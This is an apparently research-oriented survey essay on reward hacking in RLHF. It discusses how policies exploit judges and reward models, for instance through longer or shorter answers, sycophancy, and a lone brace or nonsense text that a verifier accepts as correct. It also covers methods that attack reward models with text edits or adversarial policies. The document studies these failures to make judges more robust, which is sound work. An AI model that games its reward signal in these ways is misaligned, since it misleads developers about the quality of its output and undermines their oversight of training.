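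The denominator is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ across the starting policy's responses. If the KL penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on whether responses with the trait have a higher average reward than responses without it. A trait that merely accompanies what the judge rewards will therefore spread too, even if the judge doesn't reward the trait itself. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They found that judges often gave sycophantic responses higher rewards, and that these differences changed the policy's behavior in every configuration they tested.

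The same formula shows that the polish example needs a further assumption. The optimal policy only changes the probabilities of responses the starting policy could already write, and 90% of the polished ones are correct. If 90% of the polished answers to each prompt were correct, rewarding polish would raise the share of correct answers towards 90% instead of leaving it at half.

Rewarding polish does harm if polish and correctness are correlated across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt. For example, the policy might write polished, correct answers to easy questions and rough, wrong answers to hard ones. Rewarding polish would then make the answers to hard questions neater but no more correct. It could also do harm if training instils a general habit of polishing more easily than the ability to solve the problem. That seems likely for many tasks, since each update changes parameters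 that all responses share, but it has to be tested in training runs.

### Policies that changed the feature without the quality

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a clear case of a policy exploiting its judge. The judge was a frozen critic, a network that gave each response a single score, and it was biased towards short responses. A policy trained on the raw scores stopped reasoning and shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. The average reward began 0.19 above the true accuracy of the policy's answers and rose to 0.70 above it. Performance on validation problems had fallen 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230.

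Four further runs varied how strongly the scores were corrected for length. With no correction, responses became 35.2% shorter. With progressively stronger corrections, they became 4.2% shorter, 12.8% longer and 33.6% longer. Whether the policy learned to write shorter or longer answers therefore depended on the strength of the correction. The policy could exploit even the fully corrected reward, by writing more. These runs are strong evidence of exploitation, but they don't establish that the bias towards short answers had made the critic more accurate.

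Policies trained with most judges drift towards longer answers. Zhao and colleagues had several judges relabel the same 8,000 pairs of responses, then trained policies on the new labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without sampling new responses. With the language model Qwen, the policy's responses averaged 254 tokens when the labels came from the ordinary judge and 174 when they came from a judge the researchers had corrected for length.

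### Whether a judge could use both kinds of feature

A judge can use both polish and the check. In the example, the most accurate judge ignores the check only because a single failed check is too weak to outweigh polish. With a second independent check of the same quality, wrong answers would outnumber correct ones by 32 to 18 among polished answers that fail both, so the most accurate rule would reject those answers. It would also accept unpolished answers that pass both checks, and its overall accuracy would be 92.8%. If the policy then polished everything, this rule would still be right 80% of the time.

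A judge that gives graded scores has a reason to use even one check. Suppose it scores each answer by the logarithm of the odds that the answer is correct:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Polished, passes the check | +3.6 |
| Polished, fails the check | +0.8 |
| Unpolished, passes the check | −0.8 |
| Unpolished, fails the check | −3.6 |

Its AUC is 0.95, against 0.90 for a judge that uses only polish, so a developer who measured ranking would prefer it. After the policy has learned to polish every answer, this judge still scores answers that pass the check above those that fail, so training can continue to improve the policy. The example therefore describes an extreme case, in which the judge only accepts or rejects and the fakeable feature is stronger than all the genuine evidence combined.

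A judge that uses both features can still be unsafe. The graded judge raises an answer's score by 4.4 for polish but only 2.8 for passing the check, so it scores a polished answer that fails above an unpolished one that passes. The policy therefore gains more from polish, even if polish is no easier to learn. Polish also has a maximum in this example, whereas a policy can keep making its answers longer.

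*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) constructs a small problem of this kind with eight possible responses. The judge and the true reward both give three features a weight of 1.0. The judge gives three other features a weight of 0.4, while the true reward gives them −0.1. Two responses use only these other features, but they have enough of them to receive the highest advantages from the judge, even though their true advantages are negative.

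### What the view predicts

If part of a judge's accuracy comes from features that a policy can fake, removing those features should make the judge less accurate on ordinary data and improve the policies trained against it. If the policies improved but the judge's accuracy did not fall, its reliance on those features would be a defect of training, and there would be no tradeoff.

Several experiments measured both. *ODIN* gave the judge two outputs, trained one to capture the effect of length, and used only the other as the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the judge's scores from length alone, then trained the judge so that its scores did not correlate with those predictions. Liu and colleagues added training pairs containing responses written for other prompts, so that length, formatting and stock phrases no longer distinguished preferred responses from rejected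 ones. In the table, a policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it won against fixed reference answers, adjusted for length.

| Experiment | Judge's accuracy, before → after | Trained policy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | 70.1% → 69.2% | GPT-4 and human raters preferred the new policy |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen | 70.14% → 69.75% | win rate 58.56% → 62.17% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma | 66.42% → 67.34% | win rate 57.35% → 59.47% |
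| Liu and colleagues | 80.61% → 84.15% | win rate 33.46% → 52.49% |

The policies improved every time, as the view predicts. The length adjustment might favour policies trained on length-corrected judges, but the unadjusted win rate of the Qwen policy also rose, from 61.73% to 67.32%. The judges' accuracy fell in only two of the four cases, and by less than a point. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 0.39 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.65 points for a test set of 5,000 pairs.

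The loss of accuracy was small because length was a weak predictor. The correction lowered the Qwen judge's accuracy by 7.1 points on pairs in which people had chosen the longer response and raised it by 8.8 points on the rest. The first group held 58% of the pairs, so the two changes nearly cancelled. In the polish example, the fakeable feature is right 90% of the time and removing it lowers accuracy by 10 points, but none of these experiments removed a feature nearly as predictive.

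The choice of test set can also hide a loss. RM-Bench, a benchmark for judges, has easy pairs, in which the better response has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, in which the worse response does. When *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reduced a judge's biases in a single training run, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.4% on the easy pairs and rose from 42.0% to 52.8% on the hard ones. On a mix of the two, overall accuracy would fall if more than about 57% of the pairs were easy, and rise otherwise. Liu and colleagues measured their gain on RewardBench, which includes pairs designed to catch judges misled by style, so their result does not show that accuracy would also have risen on ordinary preference data.

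Other results count more clearly against the first half of the prediction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the effects of length, answer position, hedging and stated confidence from a judge with 8 billion parameters. The judge's accuracy on the newer benchmark RewardBench 2 was 85.4% both before and after, while a smaller judge from the same family lost 1.7 points. Stronger corrections can reduce accuracy more. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), moderate debiasing improved a judge's accuracy, but accuracy dropped significantly when the debiasing term dominated training.

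The second half of the prediction can fail if a developer removes one fakeable feature and leaves others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the judge's score. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. In their runs without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the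 original judge was the better reward.

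## The view that a judge can be made robust at little cost in accuracy

Correcting a judge for one feature does not stop a policy from exploiting others. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) calls such corrections calibration, because they address biases developers have already identified. It reserves "robustness" for whether the scores stay reliable as the policy produces new outputs. Tamber and colleagues tried to improve this kind of robustness by training reward models on responses altered in several ways, much as adversarial training does with images. They concluded that robustness need not reduce accuracy. If so, judges are exploitable mainly because their training data lacked the kinds of response that exploit them, and developers can correct the errors without losing anything useful.

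### Training a judge on altered responses

The method starts from ordinary reward-model training on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. For each response $y$, the training program makes an altered version $y'$ that should be no better than the original. It does this by making simple changes to characters or words, by replacing a token with one that the judge's gradients suggest will score higher, or by inserting an unrelated sentence. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

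$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the judge's score and $w$ the weight of the penalty. If the original scores 1.0 and the altered version 1.5, the penalty is 0.25 times $w$. If the altered version scores 1.0 or less, there is no penalty, so the judge can mark damaged text down by any amount. The second term in TRADES is stricter, because it penalizes any change in the network's output.

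Tamber and colleagues also adapted PGD to text. PGD makes small changes to its input, which isn't possible with words, so they applied it to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. They perturbed the embeddings within a small limit, using one step of PGD where Mądry and colleagues used seven. Training minimizes the sum of the loss on the original text and the loss on the perturbed version.

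A combined version applies the embedding change to every example and one randomly chosen text alteration to each response. To test it, Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. They edited each rejected response until it outscored the chosen one or they reached 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each step. They also inserted unrelated sentences into the chosen responses. The table gives the results for a judge with 3 billion parameters.

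| | Ordinary training | Combined training, medium strength |
|---|---|---|
| Success of simple text edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Success of gradient-guided edits | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Success of edits proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Success of inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Loss on unaltered preference pairs | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks | 63.3% | 62.9% |

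Combined training lowered the success of the first two attacks by about 30 points, and average accuracy by only 0.4. The attacks also took more work, with the average number of steps for simple edits rising from 98 to 276. Tamber and colleagues trained 17 hardened versions of this judge, using different methods and strengths. Eleven had lower average accuracy than the ordinary judge, but never by more than 0.6 points, and the best version was one point more accurate.

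The fall in loss is weaker evidence, because Tamber and colleagues used it to choose their settings. For each method, they aimed to set the medium strength where the loss on unaltered pairs was lowest, and the low and high strengths where it was still below the ordinary judge's. The existence of such a range is still informative, because even the weakest adversarial training in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by more than two points.

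### How much robustness the judge gained

The hardened judge still has very low robust accuracy. It is robustly correct on a prompt only if editing fails on all three rejected responses, so an attack success rate of 97.0% means that it is robustly correct on at most 3% of the prompts. For simple edits, the limit is 37%. Kurakin and colleagues' network also lost little clean accuracy, and it turned out to have gained little robustness. The hardened judge's loss of accuracy may be small for the same reason.

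However, the test is severe. It allows hundreds of edits, and most of the resulting text is nonsense that a policy with a KL penalty would be unlikely to write. Tamber and colleagues made the search this strong because weaker searches can make a model look more robust than it is. They trained a document retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query, to resist simple edits. Under a weaker search, this training appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%, but under a stronger one the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78%.

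The language model's edits are harder to interpret because they leave the text fairly readable. Some may improve a rejected response, and the judge would then be right to raise its score. Tamber and colleagues suggest this as one reason many single edits of this kind raise scores. An attack on the hardened judge took 83 steps on average, and nobody checked how many of the final texts had become better answers.

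The prompts were also easier than usual. Tamber and colleagues kept only those on which every judge already scored the chosen response above all three rejected ones. This gives the judges the same starting point, but it leaves out the closer cases, where an attacker would presumably need fewer edits, so both judges would probably have lower robust accuracy on the whole benchmark.

Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. When a reranker, a model that reorders search results, was trained on simple edits, the success rate of attacks that insert sentences rose from 21.1% to between 23.0% and 28.9%, depending on the strength of the training. Protection carried over better in reward models, where medium-strength training on gradient-guided edits alone lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 73.7%. Embedding-space training lowered that rate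 only to 89.0%, and at both low and high strength it raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to about 4%. Developers who harden a judge therefore still need some idea of which errors a policy will find.

The evidence is also limited because most of these alterations damage the text. Giving high scores to misspelled or scrambled responses doesn't make a judge more accurate on ordinary data, so on either view, correcting this error should not reduce accuracy. The first view is about length, formatting and confident tone, which do predict human preferences. Combined training did not target these features, so the small loss of accuracy it caused is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by removing them.

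### A judge with a worse loss that trained better policies

Tamber and colleagues next used hardened judges as rewards. They trained ordinary, medium-strength and high-strength judges with 8 billion parameters. They then trained a Llama policy of the same size on each judge, with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.01 or 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash evaluated the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, comparing each pair in both orders.

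| | Ordinary judge | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unaltered preference pairs | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.158 |
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks | 66.9% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Policy's wins / losses against the ordinary judge's policy, β = 0.01 | | 46.3% / 42.6% | 46.5% / 42.5% |
| Policy's wins / losses against the ordinary judge's policy, β = 0.02 | | 46.1% / 39.9% | 45.8% / 38.9% |

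The high-strength judge had a slightly worse loss than the ordinary one, but the policies trained on it were better. For Tamber and colleagues, this shows that robustness has a benefit in training that static measures don't capture, and that it barely reduces accuracy. On the rival view, it is a small example of the original problem, because a developer who chose between these two judges by their loss on human preferences would have picked the one that trained the worse policy.

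The medium-strength judge makes the rival interpretation less persuasive. It had the lowest loss and the highest benchmark accuracy, and its policies were about as good as the high-strength judge's. A developer choosing among all three judges by loss or accuracy would therefore have chosen well. The difference of 0.001 in loss is also too small to be strong evidence. Loss depends on the judge's confidence as well as its accuracy, and the high-strength judge's benchmark accuracy was no lower than the ordinary judge's.

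Hardening the judge improved the policies modestly. The average gain on Gemini's scale from −2 to 2 was 0.07 with the weaker KL penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one, although all four differences were statistically significant. The ordinary judge was already a usable reward. With β at 0.01, the policy trained on it beat the untrained model in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 39.2%. These runs therefore don't show whether hardening would prevent a severe failure.

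Policies trained on hardened judges also tended to stay closer to their starting point, which Tamber and colleagues take as a sign of less reward hacking. But a policy can get better or worse whatever distance it moves, so the evidence that quality rose comes from Gemini's ratings. If Gemini has the same weaknesses as the ordinary judge, it would overrate the policy that exploited them, and the true gain from hardening would be larger than measured. If Gemini shares preferences that the hardened judge acquired in training, the true gain would be smaller. Human ratings of the policies would help settle this.

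### Training a policy to find the errors

A developer who edits text has to decide in advance which edits to try. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to find a judge's errors instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write whole responses that the judge under attack scores highly and a second judge scores poorly. The policy's reward is

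$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the score from the judge under attack and $r_2$ the score from the second judge. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ makes any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once a response passes the threshold, the policy gains mostly by lowering the second judge's score.

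The method uses disagreement between the judges as a sign of low quality. In a test with a gold reward, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 for the adversarial policy's responses, on which the judges disagreed much more. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Human raters confirmed between 79% and 100% of the resulting errors, so an adversarial policy can also be used to measure a judge's weaknesses.

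To make a judge more robust, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an above-average response from the ordinary model and labelled the adversarial one as rejected, which required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new judge from scratch, then attacked the new judge and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

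Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.29% to 83.99%. It fell by 1.1 points on ordinary chat and rose by 2.9 points on harder conversations. There is no sign of a substantial loss in these results, but the test is not entirely independent, because Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each judge to keep from its training run.

They then trained policies on the hardened judges. In the experiment with a gold reward, the policies reached a higher gold reward and showed little reward hacking. With real preference data, the policy kept improving, as scored by other models, for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary judge. But the peak gold reward during training was only slightly higher, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop would have gained little from hardening. In practice, developers have no gold reward with which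 to find that point.

The adversarial policy's errors also differed from those of a policy in ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Under their stricter standard, a response exploited the judge if it received an above-average score from the judge but a gold reward near the bottom of the ordinary range. The overtrained policy did this on only 1.3% of test prompts, while the adversarial policy, with four attempts per prompt, did it on all of them. The overtrained policy's responses were often good apart from minor quirks such as too much formatting. Correcting the adversarial policy's more extreme errors still made ordinary training more stable, perhaps because the milder errors have some of the same causes.

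Adv-RM cannot find an error that both judges make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If training on human preference data leads every judge to overrate long or confident answers, two judges will agree about those answers, and the adversarial policy will get little reward for writing them. The method is therefore best at finding errors that only one judge makes, which are the least likely to contribute to that judge's accuracy. It also took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for an ordinary judge and policy, and adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse.

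ARES, another method described in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, collects cases in which the policy and the judge both fail, uses them to repair the judge, and then trains the policy on the repaired judge. *HARVE* hardens a judge by editing the vector that converts a reward model's internal state into a score, but it measured only the judge's robustness and did not train any policies on the edited judge.

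### Robustness to unfamiliar prompts and responses

Some judges may be fragile simply because they have overfitted their training data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied this problem without an attacker. They call a judge robust if it still ranks responses correctly when the prompts, or the models that wrote the responses, are new to it.

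They trace the overfitting to the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores grows. A reward model computes its score by combining its internal representation of a response with a fixed set of weights. Those weights hardly changed in size during training, so the model widened the gap by stretching the representations, and some responses got extreme scores. To limit this, Hong and colleagues added a penalty on the average score in each training batch:

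$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w})+r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $y_{i,w}$ and $y_{i,l}$ are the chosen and rejected responses of pair $i$, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A very high score and a very low one can cancel in this average, so the formula doesn't directly prevent extreme scores. But the sizes of the internal representations varied less in the trained judges.

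Hong and colleagues trained judges on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, labelled by a gold reward model. They tested the judges on familiar prompts and response models, on new prompts, on responses from four new models, and on new prompts and new models together. The penalty brought the judges closer to the gold reward model in all four settings. With a larger judge and better data, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5% over ordinary training.

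The policies improved too. In the experiment with a gold reward, the policy trained on the regularized judge followed the gold reward more closely. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, Hong and colleagues report that a policy trained with the larger judge had a 7% higher win rate and wrote responses 40% shorter. The penalty does not refer to length, so the ordinary judge had probably been giving long answers extra reward without gaining accuracy.

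This is good evidence that some exploitability comes from poor training, and that removing that exploitability can improve accuracy. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which doesn't apply to overfitted features. Developers can therefore expect to gain both accuracy and robustness until they have removed the overfitting, and a tradeoff might appear only after that.

### Robustness to rewording

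Training judges to ignore wording causes the clearest loss of accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the examples in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing both responses or adding typing errors. They tested ten leading judges, and accuracy often fell sharply, sometimes below 50%. Among the seven dedicated reward models, the most accurate judge on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations, so the original ranking was a poor guide to accuracy on altered text.

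To make a judge more robust, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every training response, then trained the judge to predict human scores with an added penalty of

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase and α the weight. This resembles the second term in TRADES, except that the method uses whichever paraphrase the language model happened to write instead of searching for the worst one.

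| RewardBench category | Original examples, before → after | Altered examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Paraphrase training lowered accuracy on the original examples in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and raised accuracy on the altered examples in every category except safety. Wu and colleagues also trained a judge with the paraphrases as extra data but without the penalty. As would be expected from a tradeoff, this judge fell between the other two in all four categories, both in accuracy on the original examples and in how much accuracy it lost when the examples were altered.

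Wu and colleagues reply that accuracy on the original benchmark overstates how good a judge is. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, for example, the correct solution always presents its final answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the two formats lowered one judge's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A judge that stops relying on this difference in format loses accuracy on the benchmark but becomes no worse at judging mathematics.

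This explanation fits the leading judges better than the judge in the training experiment. That judge learned from HelpSteer2, a collection of open-ended conversations, so it had little chance to learn quirks specific to RewardBench. It also became less accurate on the altered examples in the safety category, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2. Accuracy may also have fallen because wording is part of quality. People prefer clear explanations to clumsy ones with the same content, and a judge that has to score both alike can't take that preference into account.

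The drop in accuracy probably also depends on the strength of the penalty. Tamber and colleagues tried paraphrase training at strengths chosen to keep the loss on unaltered pairs low. At medium strength, it lowered that loss from 0.184 to 0.171, the lowest of any method they tried on the 3-billion-parameter judge, while average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.6 points. But it gave almost no protection against their attacks. Simple edits still succeeded 92.7% of the time, so it is evidently much easier to make a judge ignore an honest paraphrase than to make it resist a search for its errors.

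The paraphrase-trained judge was the better reward despite its lower clean accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 responses, and also trained a policy to imitate the responses it picked. In both cases, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated the results better than those obtained with the ordinary judge, with a win rate of up to 59%. The same model had generated the paraphrases used to train the judge, so its ratings may have been biased towards the kind of response that the judge had learned to reward.

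## Whether the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

In *reWordBench*, the less accurate judge was the better reward, but one pair of judges can't show how accuracy usually affects training. Researchers have made three different claims about this: that beyond some point a more accurate judge trains a worse policy, that accuracy helps only weakly, and that accuracy helps but is not enough, because equally accurate judges can train very different policies.

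If the robustness–accuracy tradeoff explains why accurate judges fail, greater accuracy should make the trained policy worse, at least among the most accurate judges, because their last gains in accuracy would come from features that a policy can fake. If greater accuracy merely fails to guarantee a better policy, the tradeoff could be the reason, but so could many other things. The conclusions an experiment can support also depend on how the researchers varied accuracy and what they used as the gold reward.

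### Evidence that accuracy does harm

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate judges trained the best policies. They used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with judges for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the judges' accuracy by training them for different lengths of time. The factuality judges, for example, trained for between 2 and 1,256 steps and were 64% to 77% accurate. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a judge of intermediate accuracy, and the patterns were similar across the three policy sizes.

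Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate judges cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards that suit the task better. But the rewards from the judges that trained the best policies had no common pattern. Compared with the most accurate judge's rewards, they were higher and more variable for relevance, higher and less variable for factuality, and lower and more variable for completeness.

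The gold reward in this experiment was also weak. It combined three other reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above those of the best judges used in training, so a policy that scored higher was not necessarily better. The published settings list only one random seed, so chance alone could produce much of the paradox, because each task has one most accurate judge and several moderately accurate ones. If ten judges were equally good rewards and luck decided which trained the best policy, it would be a judge other than the most accurate one 90% of the time. To prevent reward hacking, Chen and colleagues also used a strong KL penalty and stopped any run that moved too far from its starting point, so their result is weak evidence about whether accurate judges are easier to exploit.

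*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of a more accurate judge doing harm. The paper examines verifiers for mathematics problems with known answers. A program first uses fixed rules to compare the policy's answer with the reference answer. The answers it accepts are almost always correct, but it rejects some correct answers in unfamiliar forms, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". A language model then checks the rejected answers.

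The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and used GPT-4o as the gold reward after confirming that it agreed closely with human annotators. The table's precision and recall cover only answers that the rules had rejected. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

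| Model that checks rejected answers | Precision / recall | Did the policy exploit it? | Policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules only | | no | 15.3% |
| Untrained model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 / 0.49 | no | 20.4% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 / 0.62 | yes | 17.8% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 / 0.78 | no | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate, but after about 450 training iterations the policy learned to exploit it. The policy wrote a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted this as correct. The training reward rose sharply while the gold reward fell steeply. With the verifier that had not been fine-tuned, the two rewards stayed close. Both verifiers had the same base model and trained the same policy with the same algorithm, so a change that raised accuracy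 also made the verifier a worse reward. However, fine-tuning was not the only difference, because the fine-tuned verifier also had the original question in its prompt.

This is still not the tradeoff Tsipras and colleagues describe, because accepting an opening brace doesn't make a verifier more accurate. xVerify was more accurate than both smaller verifiers, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that xVerify is harder to fool because it gives a verdict directly, while the other two first write out their reasoning, where a strange answer can cause mistakes. Size is probably not the reason, since a 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify was also more accurate than the untrained model and accepted at most 0.4% of wrong answers in each of six main categories of attack.

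The untrained verifier had similar flaws, but the policy never exploited them. In a separate test, the untrained verifier accepted answers consisting of empty symbols less often than the fine-tuned one (23.6% against 29.5%), but accepted meaningless text more often (20.8% against 10.6%). Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find these errors. A stronger policy might have exploited both verifiers, and the less accurate one would then have had no advantage.

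Robustness alone did not make a good reward either. The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but the policy trained on them alone averaged 55.0% across six benchmarks. When the untrained model was added to the rules, it recovered some of the correct answers they had rejected, and the policy's average rose to 57.3%.

### Evidence that accuracy helps

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that more accurate judges generally trained better policies. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as judges. To measure how good a judge was as a reward, they used the ratio

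$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the judge, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized directly against the gold reward. A ratio of 0.75 means that the judge produced three quarters of the improvement that the gold reward would have.

Wen and colleagues compared this ratio with each judge's accuracy on RewardBench using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. They call this a weak relationship, although it is strong enough to be useful. They also ranked the policies and averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the most accurate judge's policy. With PPO the average was 0.52, about what that policy would get by always coming second.

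In the simplest model of a judge's errors, its score is the gold reward plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, accuracy determines how much of a rise in the judge's score is real. The real share is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the gold reward and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. A judge with 75% pairwise accuracy has equal variances, so half of the rise is real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is. Under this model, optimization always raises the gold reward, and a more accurate judge is always the better reward. Accuracy can do harm only if the judge's errors are related to what the policy learns to write.

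Some of Wen and colleagues' results fit the noise model. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every judge, even though the judges' accuracies were similar, so those judges must have made errors more harmful than random noise.

But this experiment can't show whether fakeable features cause the harm. Swapping labels at random makes a judge less accurate without specifically removing its reliance on length or confident tone. The ten models also learned from versions of the same data. If they all overrate long answers, the gold reward does too, and a policy that exploits this weakness will appear to have improved.

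The correlation also depended on which responses were in the accuracy test. It was stronger for PPO when the test compared highly ranked responses with middling ones, and for best-of-n selection when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the judge's errors on good responses matter more. Testing judges on responses from the starting policy itself raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n selection.

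Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judges from different model families and used an answer key as the gold reward. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Eight other language models served as judges without being trained to judge. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was a rescaled version of the probability it assigned to "Yes, this is correct". Wang trained the policies with GRPO in 12 policy-judge pairings, each for at least 150 steps with no KL penalty and two to four random seeds.

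To measure exploitation, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pair at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. The fooled fraction is then

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and $\text{FPR}_0$ its rate before training. A value of 0 means that the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. The table lists the pairs by the judge's AUC on the policy's answers before training. The fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150, and the policy's accuracy is on 200 problems kept out of training.

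| Judge | Policy size | Judge's AUC | Final fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy, step 0 → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
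| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less. The Spearman correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The policies' own accuracy fell by 0 to 12 points in the six pairs where the judge's AUC was above 0.80, and by about 15 to 31 points in the other six. Over this range, the more accurate judge was usually the safer reward, which is the opposite of the accuracy paradox.

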